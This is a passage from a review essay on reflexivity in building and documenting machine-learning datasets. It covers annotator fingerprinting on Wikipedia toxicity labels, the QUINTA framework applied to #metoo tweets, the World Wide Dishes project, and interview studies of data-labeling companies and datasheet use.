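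In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) built a comparable instrument for fairness papers. They wanted to know how AI fairness researchers use intersectionality, the framework for studying how systems of oppression such as racism and patriarchy interact. They took six core ideas from a book by Collins and Sirma Bilge: social justice, social inequality, relationality, social power, social context and complexity. For each idea they wrote three or four guiding questions, such as "Do the authors mention power?" Every question also had to reflect what they call personal, epistemological and critical reflexivity, which roughly concern who the researchers are, what they assume about knowledge, and how their work relates to power in society. They then applied the questions to 30 papers selected from 75 search results.

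The following themes recur in Ovalle and colleagues' guiding questions, the definitions above, and practical guidance for people who work with data. They are not the categories of the 2026 codebook.

### Framing

Framing is the decision about what the problem is, and it limits everything that comes later. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, call such decisions contingencies, moments in a model's development that could have led to a different outcome. In their example of misinformation detection software, researchers who define fake news as something people write in order to deceive will look for signs of deceit in the writing, such as subjective language. If they define misinformation by its impact, they will look at how it spreads, because several studies have found that false stories spread faster than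 verified ones. The first detector could miss a sober article by an author who is sincerely wrong, while the second could flag it.

The toxic-comment team faces the same choice, perhaps without noticing. Jigsaw's definition refers to an effect, people leaving a discussion. But annotators see only the text, so their labels record guesses about the effect. The team could have looked in the archive for comments after which people actually stopped posting. That would bring problems of its own, because people also stop posting when they go to bed. Still, the team should ask itself: *what would we have built if we had studied what happened to the discussion and not what the comment looked like?*

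### Categories and ground truth

Machine-learning researchers call the labels they use to train and test a model "ground truth". The term suggests that the labels are correct. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that technical papers rarely explain why a particular source of labels deserves trust.

They use the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan to show what can go wrong. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. In early 2021, demands for a serious investigation grew and fact-checkers changed their position. During this period, Facebook automatically labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, then corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship. A model trained on verdicts from 2020 would keep applying them until somebody retrained it, regardless of where the virus came from.

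The selection of examples matters too. The data scientists in that collaboration built a dataset of roughly 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations, and about 95% of the claims are labelled "misinformation". A program that gave every claim that label would be about 95% accurate on the dataset but useless for telling misinformation from other claims. The imbalance probably arises because fact-checkers spend their time on claims they already suspect, which is sensible for fact-checking but makes the dataset unrepresentative of what people say online.

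Miceli and colleagues are concerned with the categories themselves. A dataset form may ask whether the data identify groups by race, and a conscientious team will answer that they do and list the groups. Readers then know which categories the dataset uses but not why anyone thought they were adequate. In the toxic-comment dataset, the two labels leave no room for an insult between friends, or for a comment that is rude and also right. The team's question is *who decided that two labels were enough, and which comments did not fit either of them?*

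### Power

In this literature, power is mainly the ability to make decisions that other people have to live with. Ovalle and colleagues found that fairness papers, if they mention power at all, mostly discuss it as operating within AI development. In the toxic-comment project, that would mean who chose the annotators and who set the cut-off. Outside the project, a publisher has the power to remove comments automatically, and most commenters cannot find out why theirs disappeared.

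The Alan Turing Institute uses what it calls a positionality matrix. Team members review their personal characteristics, group identifications, socioeconomic status, education and work background, and then the composition of the team and the institution around it. For each, they ask how far it is a source of power and advantage or of marginalisation and disadvantage. They then consider how this influences their ability to identify the people the project will affect. This last step makes the matrix more useful than a list of identities, because it connects a trait to a task the team has to perform, and other people can check the result. For example, if three computer scientists list the people a classifier will affect and leave out the moderators whose jobs it will change, anyone who knows a moderator can point out the omission.

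The team could ask who had the power to change the definition of "toxic", and whether that included anybody who receives these comments or gets flagged for writing them. In the invented team's case, nobody from either group would have had that power. The definition could still be right, but the team has no good reason to be confident that it is.

### Context

Context covers the circumstances in which the data arose and in which people will use the finished system. D'Ignazio and Klein, quoted by Miceli and colleagues, recommend considering "the cooking process that produces 'raw' data". Ovalle and colleagues add the researchers' own surroundings. For example, researchers who acknowledge that they work in the Global North can more easily see which people their fairness tasks focus on. Ovalle and colleagues also warn against treating a varied population as uniform, for example by optimising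 a system for "Indigenous people" in general.

Archivists were asking where a collection came from, who kept it and what they threw away long before computer scientists took up such questions. Wu, Zogheib and colleagues (2024) evaluate how machine-learning researchers develop datasets by the standards of data curation, a neighbouring field.

The toxic-comment team should ask, as an archivist would, what happened to the comments before the team got them. If the news sites had moderators, they probably deleted the worst comments before the archive became public. A classifier trained on what was left may be good at recognising borderline rudeness but have seen very few outright threats. Asking about the archive's history takes little introspection, but the team will do it only if it has stopped thinking of the archive as a neutral sample of conversation.

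### Consequences

Much practical guidance is about the effects a dataset might have. Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) are meant to help researchers think about the potential impacts of using a dataset, and to use their answers in deciding how to conduct the research or describe its strengths and limitations. The questions come from the company's ethics review and responsible AI programmes, and they supplement formal review by an ethics board. They are for people who use a dataset, whereas most documentation forms are for those who create one. This extension is sensible because a dataset can be harmless for one purpose and misleading for another.

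Researchers can reflect on a system's impacts without being reflexive. The toxic-comment team could write two careful pages on how its classifier might silence speakers of African American English without mentioning itself. To be reflexive, the team would also have to address something like which harms it thought of at once, which it heard about from someone else, and why it missed those. If it heard about every harm to dialect speakers from outsiders, it has learned that it may miss similar harms in its next project too.

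### Action

Several of these writers insist that examination should lead to action. Ovalle and colleagues follow Collins and Bilge in arguing that inquiry alone does not advance social justice and that people have to turn critical analysis into critical practice. For them, this practice includes designing systems with groups that AI has harmed, rather than relying on preconceptions about what those groups need.

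A reader who does not share the political aims can still accept the weaker claim that an examination is not worth the time if it could never have changed anything. The team should then ask what it did differently as a result. "Nothing" can be an honest answer, and even the right one. For example, a team might check its labels against other people's, find close agreement, and keep its definition. It should still report the comparison so that readers know it checked.

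### Disclosure beyond the dataset

If the important decisions are made before the data is collected, documentation that begins with the data will miss them. For this reason, researchers are also called on to disclose their problem statement, affiliations and funding.

Some of this is already common. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, asks who created a dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. Miceli and colleagues consider such questions insufficient because the answers name people without showing how they influenced the data. They have a point, since readers who see only that the toxic-comment team was "funded by a social media company" may suspect the worst or think nothing of it. The team would show how the funding changed its work if it wrote, "Our funder ranks comments one at a time for its moderators, so we dropped our plan to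 label whole conversations."

Affiliations and funding have an advantage over the personal traits in a typical positionality statement because outsiders can often check them and disclosing them seldom reveals anything private. They also bear on the bias that Bourdieu thought colleagues were likely to share and therefore overlook. A problem statement is harder to assess because researchers usually write it after they know how the project turned out, when the route they took seems obvious. A team could reduce the effect of hindsight by writing down its reasons for building a classifier before it collects any data, then publishing that version with the dataset.

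More questions will not help if people avoid them. While developing the datasheet, Gebru and colleagues found that product teams were likely to skip questions about legal and ethical considerations if these were grouped in a separate section. They removed the section and moved its questions to the relevant stages of dataset creation. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that dataset creators would not have to make legal judgements. These changes were probably wise, since a datasheet is useful only if people fill it in. But reflexivity requires people to judge themselves, and they can avoid doing that at least as easily as they can avoid making legal judgements.

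### Why it is hard to write a procedure

Reflexivity is hard to define partly because the same writers use the word for different kinds of thing. Miceli and colleagues define it as a collective consideration, describe documentation as a set of reflexive practices, and later call reflexivity "a state of awareness". An organisation can schedule a practice and inspect the resulting document, but it cannot easily check a state of awareness. The researchers also warn that companies may treat documentation as an administrative exercise if regulators simply demand it.

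The meaning of reflexivity also changes as later work adopts the term. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) cites Miceli and colleagues for the instruction that researchers must document "with reflexivity", which it explains as aiming to uncover obscure discretionary decisions, such as those involving power dynamics, and to understand how they affect the dataset. Miceli and colleagues hold that reflexivity has to come before good documentation, whereas the later work makes it a goal of the documentation. A team reading the later work could reasonably conclude that it should begin by filling in the documentation form.

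*Power to the People* (2022) discusses the Data Cards Playbook, a set of participatory activities for documenting datasets, and links reflexivity with critical evaluation and feedback on an artefact or process. It presents reflexivity as valuable partly because it builds trust among the people involved and makes the result seem legitimate. These aims are respectable, but they can conflict with honest self-examination. If a team building a toxic-comment dataset discovers that nobody involved understood a tenth of the comments, readers should trust the dataset less.

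It is also unclear who should do the examining. Individual prompts take little effort, and one conscientious person can work through them, but that person may have no authority to change the project. A collective examination can include the people who have that authority, but it also gives them a say in what the record contains. Annotators who depend on a client for their next job have a strong incentive to tell the client that the instructions were fine. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications on dataset documentation and argues for institutional solutions over individual ones. For example, an institution could protect annotators who complain or give a team paid time to relabel its data. But an institution that wants proof of reflexivity from many teams will be tempted to ask for something it can count.

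Counting has its own problems. Ovalle and colleagues, for example, recorded a paper as having a characteristic, such as attention to social power, if it answered at least one of the relevant guiding questions, explicitly or implicitly. Three annotators evaluated 11 of the 30 papers, and their agreement on the six characteristics was moderate to high. Under this rule, however, two annotators can agree that a paper attends to power while disagreeing about which questions it answers. Their agreement also does not show that a paper's authors examined themselves, because a single sentence about power may be enough to count. Ovalle and colleagues use the questions to see where a field concentrates its efforts, and say they are not a checklist for deciding who has "truly" engaged with intersectionality. A generous rule does little harm for that purpose, but if reviewers used it to accept or reject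 papers, many authors would soon add a single sentence about power to satisfy it.

Alejandro wants to turn reflexivity into a set of methods that people can teach and use, but acknowledges that there are still no good criteria for telling whether it has worked. In *Reflexivity*, the internet researcher Markham (2017) calls it "more an ideological approach than a series of actions", but thinks techniques can encourage it. Markham compares it to a sense that people develop through practice, as they learn to notice what had been too small or peripheral to see. If that is right, a procedure can give the toxic-comment team chances to notice that it never asked what the moderators had deleted, but whether anyone notices will depend on who takes part and how much practice they have had.

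## Researchers who applied reflexivity to their own projects

Several researchers have applied reflexivity to their own work and published accounts of how it went. These accounts can show that the practice is feasible with real data, but not that it improves research. The person who invented the method usually also used it and judged the result, and there was no similar project without the method for comparison. It is more useful to look for decisions that changed because of the exercise, which some of these researchers report.

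### Locating a model among people

Cambo and Gergle propose supplementing ordinary self-examination with computational reflexivity, which they define as "computational methods and ways of thinking that facilitate reflexivity in data science". A data scientist whose classifier learns from a million labels can't think about her relationship to each of the thousands of annotators, as a researcher who interviews twenty people can, and those annotators shape the result along with her.

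Researchers use reflexivity to study model positionality, the social and cultural position of a model in relation to the people who build it, label its data and depend on its decisions. To find a model's position, a data scientist compares its labels with the labels people give to the same kind of material. If a toxicity classifier's labels mostly match those of annotators who object to swearing and mostly differ from those of annotators who don't, its position is closer to the first group's, whatever its developers intended. A model can have a position without having opinions, because the position depends only on whose decisions the model's decisions most resemble.

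Their test case was a well-known dataset of comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. It has 159,686 comments and 1,598,289 labels from 3,591 annotators, who rated each comment on a scale from −2, "very toxic", to +2, "very healthy". Jigsaw used the same dataset to build models for Perspective API.

### Annotator fingerprinting

Cambo and Gergle build on CrowdTruth, a framework whose developers treat disagreement between annotators as information about the material. CrowdTruth represents one annotator's judgement of one item as a row of zeros with a 1 under the chosen label. If V(w,u) is the row for annotator w and comment u, then adding the rows of everyone who labeled the comment gives its overall profile:

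V(u) = Σ V(w,u), summed over all annotators w

If six annotators rate a comment −2 and four rate it +1, the profile is (6, 0, 0, 4, 0). This preserves the minority view that a majority label would discard.

Researchers can also compare two annotators' rows to see how much they agree, but only on comments that both labeled. The Wikipedia annotators labeled about 445 comments each on average. Two annotators who were each given that many comments at random from the collection would have about one in common.

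Annotator fingerprinting gets around this problem by comparing how people label *kinds* of comments:

1. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each comment as a mixture of these topics. Cambo and Gergle tried between 2 and 20 topics and settled on 13, which fitted the data best.
2. For each annotator, the data scientist sorts the comments by the label that the annotator gave them and combines the topic mixtures within each pile.
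3. The results go into a table with a row for each topic and a column for each label. This table is the annotator's fingerprint. With 13 topics and five labels, it contains 65 numbers.
4. The data scientist writes out each table as one long list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An invented example has two topics, insults and war, and two labels, toxic and healthy. Ann's fingerprint is (3, 1, 1, 3), so she mostly rates insults as toxic and war as healthy. Ben labeled twice as many comments in the same proportions, so his fingerprint is (6, 2, 2, 6). Their similarity is 40/40, or 1, because the measure ignores how many comments each person labeled. Cleo mostly rates both topics as healthy, and her fingerprint is (1, 3, 1, 3). Her similarity to Ann is 16/20, or 0.8.

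The method assumes that people with similar positions give similar labels to similar comments, but topics are only a rough guide to which comments are similar. "You're an idiot" and "he called me an idiot" use nearly the same words, though the first is an insult and the second reports one. Cambo and Gergle also concede that their comparison ignores the order of the labels, so it counts −2 and −1 as being as far apart as −2 and +2.

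### Position mining and the Wikipedia comments

Once every annotator has a fingerprint, the data scientist can look for groups of annotators with similar fingerprints, which Cambo and Gergle call position mining. They first compressed the fingerprints into fewer dimensions with the UMAP algorithm, then ran DBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and leaves out doubtful cases. They found two main clusters, one of 1,730 annotators and one of 900. The other 961 annotators, more than a quarter of the total, belonged to neither.

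The researchers judged the clusters by silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group are close together and far from other groups. The clusters scored 0.37, up from 0.29 without the compression, while groups based on demographic traits all scored below 0.02. This supports their argument that a data scientist shouldn't assume that people in a demographic group, such as women, share a view of toxicity. But the comparison favours the clusters, because DBSCAN searched for tight groups and could drop annotators who didn't fit, whereas a grouping by age has to include everybody.

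Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.45 for the annotators of this dataset, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considered the minimum for even tentative conclusions. To find out what divided the two clusters, Cambo and Gergle counted words from 210 categories in the comments that each annotator had rated toxic, and tested whether the counts differed between the clusters. The counts differed most for words of negative emotion, and swearing and ridicule were also among the largest differences. In one comment, an editor tells another to shut up and calls them a racist for rejecting the philosophy behind acupuncture. The larger cluster rated it very toxic, while the smaller one rated it a healthy contribution.

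Cambo and Gergle suggest that the larger cluster cares more about decorum. They may be right, but the 25 categories with the largest gaps also include toys and driving. Because the test uses total word counts, part of the difference could come from one cluster labeling more comments toxic overall.

Cambo then labeled 97 comments, chosen to range from those the clusters agreed on to those that divided them most, and took notes. Many of the comments were fragments of longer arguments. One editor complained that the CIA kept deleting links from an article, and an annotator's rating of that comment probably depends on whether the annotator believes the claim. Cambo expected to land in the middle of the larger cluster but landed near its border with the smaller one. Cambo attributed this to comments in which editors repeat other people's swearing to complain about it, which are hard to rate out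 of context. The choice of comments may also have contributed, since the other annotators saw random comments while Cambo's sample deliberately included many divisive ones.

The last step was to give fingerprints to classifiers. Those trained on one cluster's labels mostly landed near that cluster. Those trained on everyone's labels landed in very different places depending on a setting that controls how closely a model fits its training data. A team would normally choose the classifiers that best predicted the most common label, but these landed in an area with very few annotators. A team that follows standard practice could therefore end up with a model whose judgements match hardly anyone's. Cambo and Gergle offer this only as a hypothesis, because a two-dimensional map of 65 numbers can mislead.

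The project didn't change any decisions about a working model. Cambo had expected to learn how to improve the classifier but learned mainly that the labeling task gave annotators little chance to express their values. The pair did arrive at a sharper question for whoever runs such a system: does civil discussion matter more than the quality of the articles? They also describe possible next steps, such as giving less weight to a cluster that tends to mark African American English as toxic. They didn't try this, so nobody knows whether the resulting classifier would have served Wikipedia's editors better.

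Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea to large language models in *From Bias to Positionality*. They argue that "bias" means deviation from a standard, and that no obvious standard exists when a model writes a story or discusses politics. They propose asking instead what position the model appears to speak from. They treat a model as a series of layers, from the training text to the conversation with a user, and at each layer they separate the makers' position, the behaviour they intended and the behaviour that resulted. For example, the builders of C4, a large collection of web text, meant to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African American English. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue for this approach but report no trial of it, so there is no changed decision to describe.

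### QUINTA, stage by stage

Boyd's framework needs no special software. QUINTA stands for Quantitative Intersectional Data, and its three tenets are user inclusion, methods, and the researcher's position in relation to the data. Boyd turns each tenet into a question, adapting a set of questions that Cole wrote for psychologists, and asks a version of it at six stages of a project. In condensed form, they are:

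| Stage | Who is included in the data? | How might the methods embed or amplify inequality? | What is the researcher's position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Does the plan allow for diversity? Does the literature review cover the history of inequality around the issue? | Does the review also cover inequality in the history of the proposed techniques? | Why do this research, and what does the researcher gain? What story does she want to tell, and could it harm or erase anyone? |
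| Collection | Has she thought about neglected groups? Whom does she centre? | Do the sources make unequal visibility worse? | Whom does she include or exclude, and why? |
| Cleaning | Does the cleaning reinforce the dominant account? | Do the techniques exaggerate unequal visibility? | Whom does the cleaning silence or amplify, and how can she fix it? |
| Exploration | Are her measures adequate for these data? | Does she trace differences to structural inequalities that the techniques produce? | Whom do the models she is exploring silence or amplify? |
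| Modelling | Does the evaluation consider diversity in the data and the outcomes? | Does she test for similarities as well as differences between groups? | Why is this the best model, and whom does it silence or amplify? |
| Interpretation | Does she present one group's experience as universal? | How do the algorithms and statistics enhance inequalities in the results? | Whom does her interpretation silence or amplify? |

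Boyd demonstrates the questions on Twitter data about #metoo. The activist Tarana Burke founded the "me too" movement in 2006 to support women of color, and the hashtag spread after a tweet by the actress Alyssa Milano in October 2017. According to Boyd, earlier studies largely repeated the news coverage and focused on affluent white women in Hollywood. She wanted to find the survivors those studies had missed.

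This aim first affected how Boyd collected data. Earlier researchers had mostly sampled tweets at random or from a general stream, which favours the most active users. Boyd used snowball sampling, starting from Burke and Milano. She added an account if it had used #metoo and someone already in the sample had mentioned it.

She then built a network of hashtags and analysed it in two ways. In the conventional version, she removed the hashtags with the fewest connections to make the main communities stand out. In the QUINTA version, she kept those and removed the most connected hashtag, #metoo itself, which reduced the number of connections from 83 to 65. The conventional version showed general support for the movement and tags such as #timesup, while the QUINTA version showed #metooqueer, #metoodisabled, #metoomuslim and #metooblackchurch. Boyd also judged the results by the variety of hashtags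 rather than by likes and retweets, which favour large communities.

The cleaning stage went less well. Boyd had excluded tweets in languages other than English because of technical trouble with their characters. In answering the questions, she identified the people this left out, above all speakers of East Asian languages and probably Spanish-speaking Americans, but she did not restore the tweets. She also reports that Indigenous communities in the United States were entirely missing. Other researchers can at least see these gaps, but she does not say how to fix them.

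Boyd comes closer to a comparison than anyone else here, since she ran the analysis with and without her approach. But she ran both versions herself and judged them by the variety of hashtags, which one version was designed to increase. Small groups are easier to see in almost any network once the largest hub is gone. Removing #metoo was therefore sensible for finding small groups, but a researcher who wanted to know what most people were saying would have been right to keep it.

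It is also hard to tell how much the questions contributed. Boyd was looking for marginalised communities from the start, and the paper applies the questions to an analysis from her 2021 dissertation. Another researcher with the same aim might have removed #metoo without using the questions. A fairer test would give several teams the same tweets and aim, but give the questions to only half of them. People who did not know which teams had used QUINTA would then judge the results. Researchers have begun to try other reflexive tools with people who did not invent them.

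Boyd warns that QUINTA could become a "fig leaf" if people use it carelessly. She designed it for a researcher or team working without the affected community, partly because many teams lack the resources to involve that community. Researchers working this way can find only the gaps they can imagine.

### World Wide Dishes and its ambassadors

The organisers of World Wide Dishes had much more outside help. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Human Labour of Data Work* how volunteers, most of them in Africa, contributed 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The organisers wanted data on foods that web-scraped datasets leave out or lump together. "Community ambassadors" recruited contributors in their home regions and passed complaints back to the organisers.

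Hall started the project at Oxford. Although she is originally from South Africa, she thought her place at a prestigious Western university gave her too much power over other communities' cultural data, so she invited members of those communities to co-lead the project and be co-authors.

Most of the other changes came from feedback during the project. Ambassadors pointed out that contributors could not understand the university's consent form even in translation, so the organisers wrote a short one. The organisers had planned to use mailing lists and social media, but set up WhatsApp groups when contributors asked for them. They built the website for phones and slow connections, and 62% of contributors used a mobile device. Focus groups led them to add questions about cultural details they would not have thought of, such as what time of day people eat a dish. When one ambassador noticed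 that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, were underrepresented, she contacted a Hausa acquaintance, who shared the website.

These changes helped people take part, but good user testing might have produced many of them without anyone discussing reflexivity. The organisers' ties to the contributors may have mattered most, because people tend to complain more freely to someone they know.

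The organisers kept planning documents and notes on feedback from November 2023 to April 2024. Between August and October 2024, after data collection had ended, nine of them recorded reflections, four in voice notes and five in writing. Dalal, an experienced ethnographer who had not helped build the dataset, wrote the prompts for these reflections. The reflections helped turn the organisers' attention to the ambassadors' unpaid and mostly invisible work, which became the subject of the paper.

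Keeping notes during a project is a sensible precaution, because people who remember a success tend to make their decisions sound wiser than they were. However, notes do not make up for the fact that only organisers wrote reflections. For example, Hall and colleagues report that a contributor had asked a mother and grandmother about a recipe, but they quote an ambassador's summary rather than the contributor's own words. Contributors might have been blunter about working without pay, which also troubled some of the ambassadors.

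The project's public leaderboard credits all 33 dishes from the Philippines to one contributor. That person may know Philippine cooking very well, but users of the dataset should know that the country's entries come from one person's experience.

### Examining a whole conference

Researchers can also apply reflexivity to an entire field, as Bourdieu wanted. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 224 papers in the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021, analysed who cited whom, and surveyed people involved in the conference. They found that 69% of the papers dealt with fairness, but only 26% with accountability and 26% with transparency, although the conference is named after all three. Only 23 papers used original empirical datasets.

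The five researchers also say that they all hold liberal, progressive or left-wing views, that they generally like the conference, and that they began the study convinced the conference needed more variety in its topics and politics. This is useful to readers because it shows which findings the researchers expected. Their statement that the team represents a variety of genders, ethnicities and backgrounds is much less informative.

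Laufer and colleagues sent their survey to 918 people, of whom 60 replied. None of the 54 who described their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The low response rate makes it risky to generalise, but if the field does lean this way, a left-leaning team that surveys left-leaning colleagues will struggle to find the assumptions they all share, as Harding predicted. The team could at least report that other views were missing.

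The exercise affected some choices in the study. Because the researchers knew how much respondents cared about the conference, they let respondents say what "impact" ought to mean. They also decided not to pay respondents, in case payment seemed insulting. The study's main suggestions came from respondents and were for the conference and its researchers. One was that the organisers should be more open about peer review and relations with industry. The study does not record any change that the conference made as a result.

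### Three researchers and their own training

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) examine the research communities that trained them. The three are graduate students who work on AI and felt out of place among their colleagues. They recorded 16 hours of discussion over six months, then looked for themes in the notes separately before agreeing on a common account. They call the method collaborative autoethnography, in which a group of researchers analyses its own experience.

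One of their stories comes from an introductory data science course, where students had to predict insurance risk from medical records and remove patients whose data were unusual. The three realised that they belonged to groups the procedure removed. Students were asked in a discussion question to consider the people they were dropping, but the assignment then continued with the reduced dataset, so their reflection did not change the method.

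Raman and colleagues connect such experiences to abstraction, the programmer's habit of leaving out details to make a problem manageable. They describe four harmful forms:

- **Testimony abstraction** strips people of the standing to contribute knowledge, as when colleagues dismiss a critic as not technical enough.
- **Purpose abstraction** separates the goal of a project from the way researchers carry it out or measure success.
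- **Position abstraction** removes differences in power and experience from the data.
- **Affect abstraction** is the emotional distance that lets researchers tolerate harm connected with their work.

They offer these categories to help other people interpret their own experiences, not as a general theory. That scope is right for three people's recollections, especially since the teachers never give their side. Removing unusual records is sometimes correct, for example when a typing error lists a patient's age as 430. The students' stronger complaint is that the course gave them no principled way to weigh a clean pattern against the people it left out.

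The conversations changed the direction of the researchers' work more than any dataset or model. They had found one another and a more welcoming group of scholars from several disciplines, and they decided to look for a larger community that does critical work on AI.

To protect themselves and the people in their stories, Raman and two colleagues leave out details such as the type of lab and the subfield, and do not say which of them experienced what. In their positionality statement, they say that one of them is queer and one is disabled, but not who. They acknowledge that these omissions make their accounts harder for readers to evaluate. Being more specific would be riskier for graduate students than for a senior professor, because students may still need references from the people they are writing about.

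## Interviews and fieldwork on how documentation is produced

Unlike Boyd, Hall and Raman, most people who produce training data have not chosen to examine their own work, and many label images for clients they will never meet. In a few studies, these people, and the engineers and researchers who use their data, explain what they write down and why they leave the rest out.

### Two labeling companies

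In 2019 Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks observing two companies that collect and label images for computer vision. Both practise "impact sourcing", deliberately hiring people from marginalised communities. The Buenos Aires company, which the researchers call Emérita, had about 200 data workers. It recruited young people living in slums, and most of its staff worked four-hour shifts at the minimum wage. Action Data, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 contractors, and it paid refugees from the Middle East per picture or annotation.

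Sixteen of the thirty interviews were long conversations with workers and managers at the two companies. The other fourteen covered how clients write instructions and who keeps records. Four of these were at the same companies, four were with managers of labeling companies in Kenya, India and Iraq, and six were with computer vision practitioners at companies in Germany, Spain and the United States. The researchers had gone to Buenos Aires and Sofia mainly to study working practices in general, so their findings about documentation rely more on the interviews than on their observations. They describe four obstacles.

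The number of people involved in producing a dataset can make it harder to document. A European company that makes identity-checking systems ordered face images from Action Data in five ethnic categories: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. Eva, Action Data's founder, thought it "very debatable" that these could classify people around the world, but the categories were not negotiable. Anyone who later used the images would see the categories but not the supplier's doubts about them. An intern who was auditing Action Data said the company would document its work more openly "if the customer demands it", but had never heard of a customer doing so. Clients also treat details of their products as confidential, which discourages their suppliers from sharing records.

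Another obstacle is that people keep records for conflicting purposes. Labeling companies keep them to preserve know-how, improve their methods, prove that they followed the client's instructions and, occasionally, describe a dataset they publish. They also use records to monitor staff. At Emérita, a checker from outside the team notes who made each mistake, even if the team corrects it before the client notices. A worker who wrote in such a file that she didn't know how to label an image would be giving her employer evidence against her. Because reflexivity depends on people admitting doubt, this may be the worst of the four obstacles to it.

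Documentation also felt like a burden, especially to the computer vision companies, which were the least inclined to do it. Emmanuel, an engineer in Barcelona, said that documenting was not one of his tasks and that he could not miss a deadline to do it. Nati, who worked on improving Emérita's processes, gave the example of a client who buys eighty hours of work on a short project. Spending twenty of those hours on documentation would use a quarter of the time the client paid for.

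Finally, other people often cannot find or understand the documents. Emérita had written the same project objectives in three places and kept its staff lists in two systems, so people lost track of what had been recorded. In Sofia, Eva had heard complaints that workers asked questions the training documents already answered. Many of those workers did not speak English well, so the documents may have been at fault. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which draws on 55 interviews with data workers in Venezuela and Argentina and with managers and clients, also found instructions that were not in the workers' own languages. Clients also withheld information from workers about the system their labels were for.

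### Why reflexivity should be collective and come first

Because of these obstacles, Miceli and colleagues want reflexivity to be collective and to come before documentation. People won't think a powerful client's instruction is worth explaining until someone has questioned it, and no one person in the chain knows enough to question it alone. Reflexivity also has to be part of the job, or people will postpone it as they already postpone documentation.

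The interviews support the collective part well. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, adds that a narrow focus on individual behaviour can lead to blaming the workers alone. However, *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), based on interviews and observation, found that workers' positions also influence how they collect and label data, and that when clients' instructions ignore this, there are unintended results such as social biases.

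The claim that important decisions seem self-evident is harder to establish from interviews, because people cannot report what they don't notice. Eva had noticed the problem with the five categories, but her client didn't want to hear about it. Similarly, academics who involve communities in building AI told the interviewers for *RelAItionship Building* (2025) far more about how they had recruited participants than they had put in their papers. So people have some of the information missing from documents and would give it if asked. A direct question and a reason to answer it might do more to bring out that information than deeper self-examination.

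Miceli and colleagues suggest four incentives that might persuade companies to adopt reflexive documentation:

- **Preserving knowledge.** Know-how survives when workers leave, and new staff need less training.
- **Accountability between organisations.** Records show who decided what, which helps to settle disputes between clients and suppliers.
- **Auditability.** A company can trace a problem to its source before the public finds it, or respond faster afterwards.
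- **Regulation.** The law could encourage reflexivity, provided that it takes account of the relations between companies, so that powerful ones cannot avoid their duties by outsourcing the work.

The first three are good reasons to keep records, but a company could get all three benefits without asking whether five ethnic categories make sense. Auditability could even discourage candour, since a company that expects outsiders to read its files may prefer that nobody write down doubts.

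### What happened when the companies documented more

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) continued the work with both companies. *Documenting Data Production Processes* reports on two and a half years of research, with 33 interviews and five workshops. The Buenos Aires company, now code-named Alamo, had changed its practices after the researchers told it that its records served mostly to measure workers. It asked staff what they wanted documented, dropped some old practices and built a wiki for each project.

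Clients liked the wikis, and some began to edit them. But Alamo's staff did most of the writing, and one team leader described "new documents and new guidelines all the time". Another had begun to wonder who the documentation was for, because the team now focused on what the client wanted to read. In the workshops, some workers had to be reminded that they could consult other projects' wikis. Others wanted fuller access, which managers resisted because clients had asked for confidentiality.

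The researchers repeatedly asked Alamo to bring a client to the workshops, but it declined. It also turned down a session for workers without their managers present, citing scheduling. Action Data agreed to one for workers in Syria who by then carried out most of its projects through a partner organisation. But managers would fill in Action Data's new forms, and workers had no access to its project database.

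This is stronger evidence about causes than a single round of interviews, because the researchers could see what happened after a company started to document more. At Alamo, the company's own staff did the extra work and the content shifted towards what the client wanted, even though the company had begun by asking workers what they needed. This supports the view that documentation does not produce reflexivity by itself. It does not test the more hopeful claim that documentation improves when reflexivity comes first.

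### Engineers who could have asked a colleague

People in much better jobs also leave things out, so low pay and powerful clients cannot be the whole explanation. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, studied 14 practitioners on four teams at one large technology company. They interviewed each practitioner, asked them to answer the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again. A few practitioners departed from the instructions, and the researchers had 11 datasheets to analyse, only one of which was consistently detailed.

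Participants tended to answer the first part of a question and skip the request for details. When they did not know something, they often left the answer blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one checked an answer with somebody else. Data scientists who received finished data knew little about its collection and trusted that other teams had done it properly. Five participants said more or less "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use their dataset.

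The people interviewed cared most about whether company policy permitted them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should. The interviewers had to prompt people, some more than once, before they connected the questions with responsible AI, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Researchers designed documentation forms largely to support that effort.

One data scientist said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." But lack of time may not fully explain the thin answers. The person who wrote the detailed datasheet spent five or six hours on it, but only one or two of those answering the questions and the rest noting where the company already kept the information. The others spent between half an hour and three hours, so some of them may have spent as long on poor answers as this person did on good ones. Most participants were thinking of their own needs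 and struggled to imagine a reader who had never seen the data.

Filling in the form made some participants think, and one began to consider other datasets while doing it. Many wanted software to complete as much of the form as possible, but Heger and colleagues point out that automation would conflict with the aim of prompting reflection.

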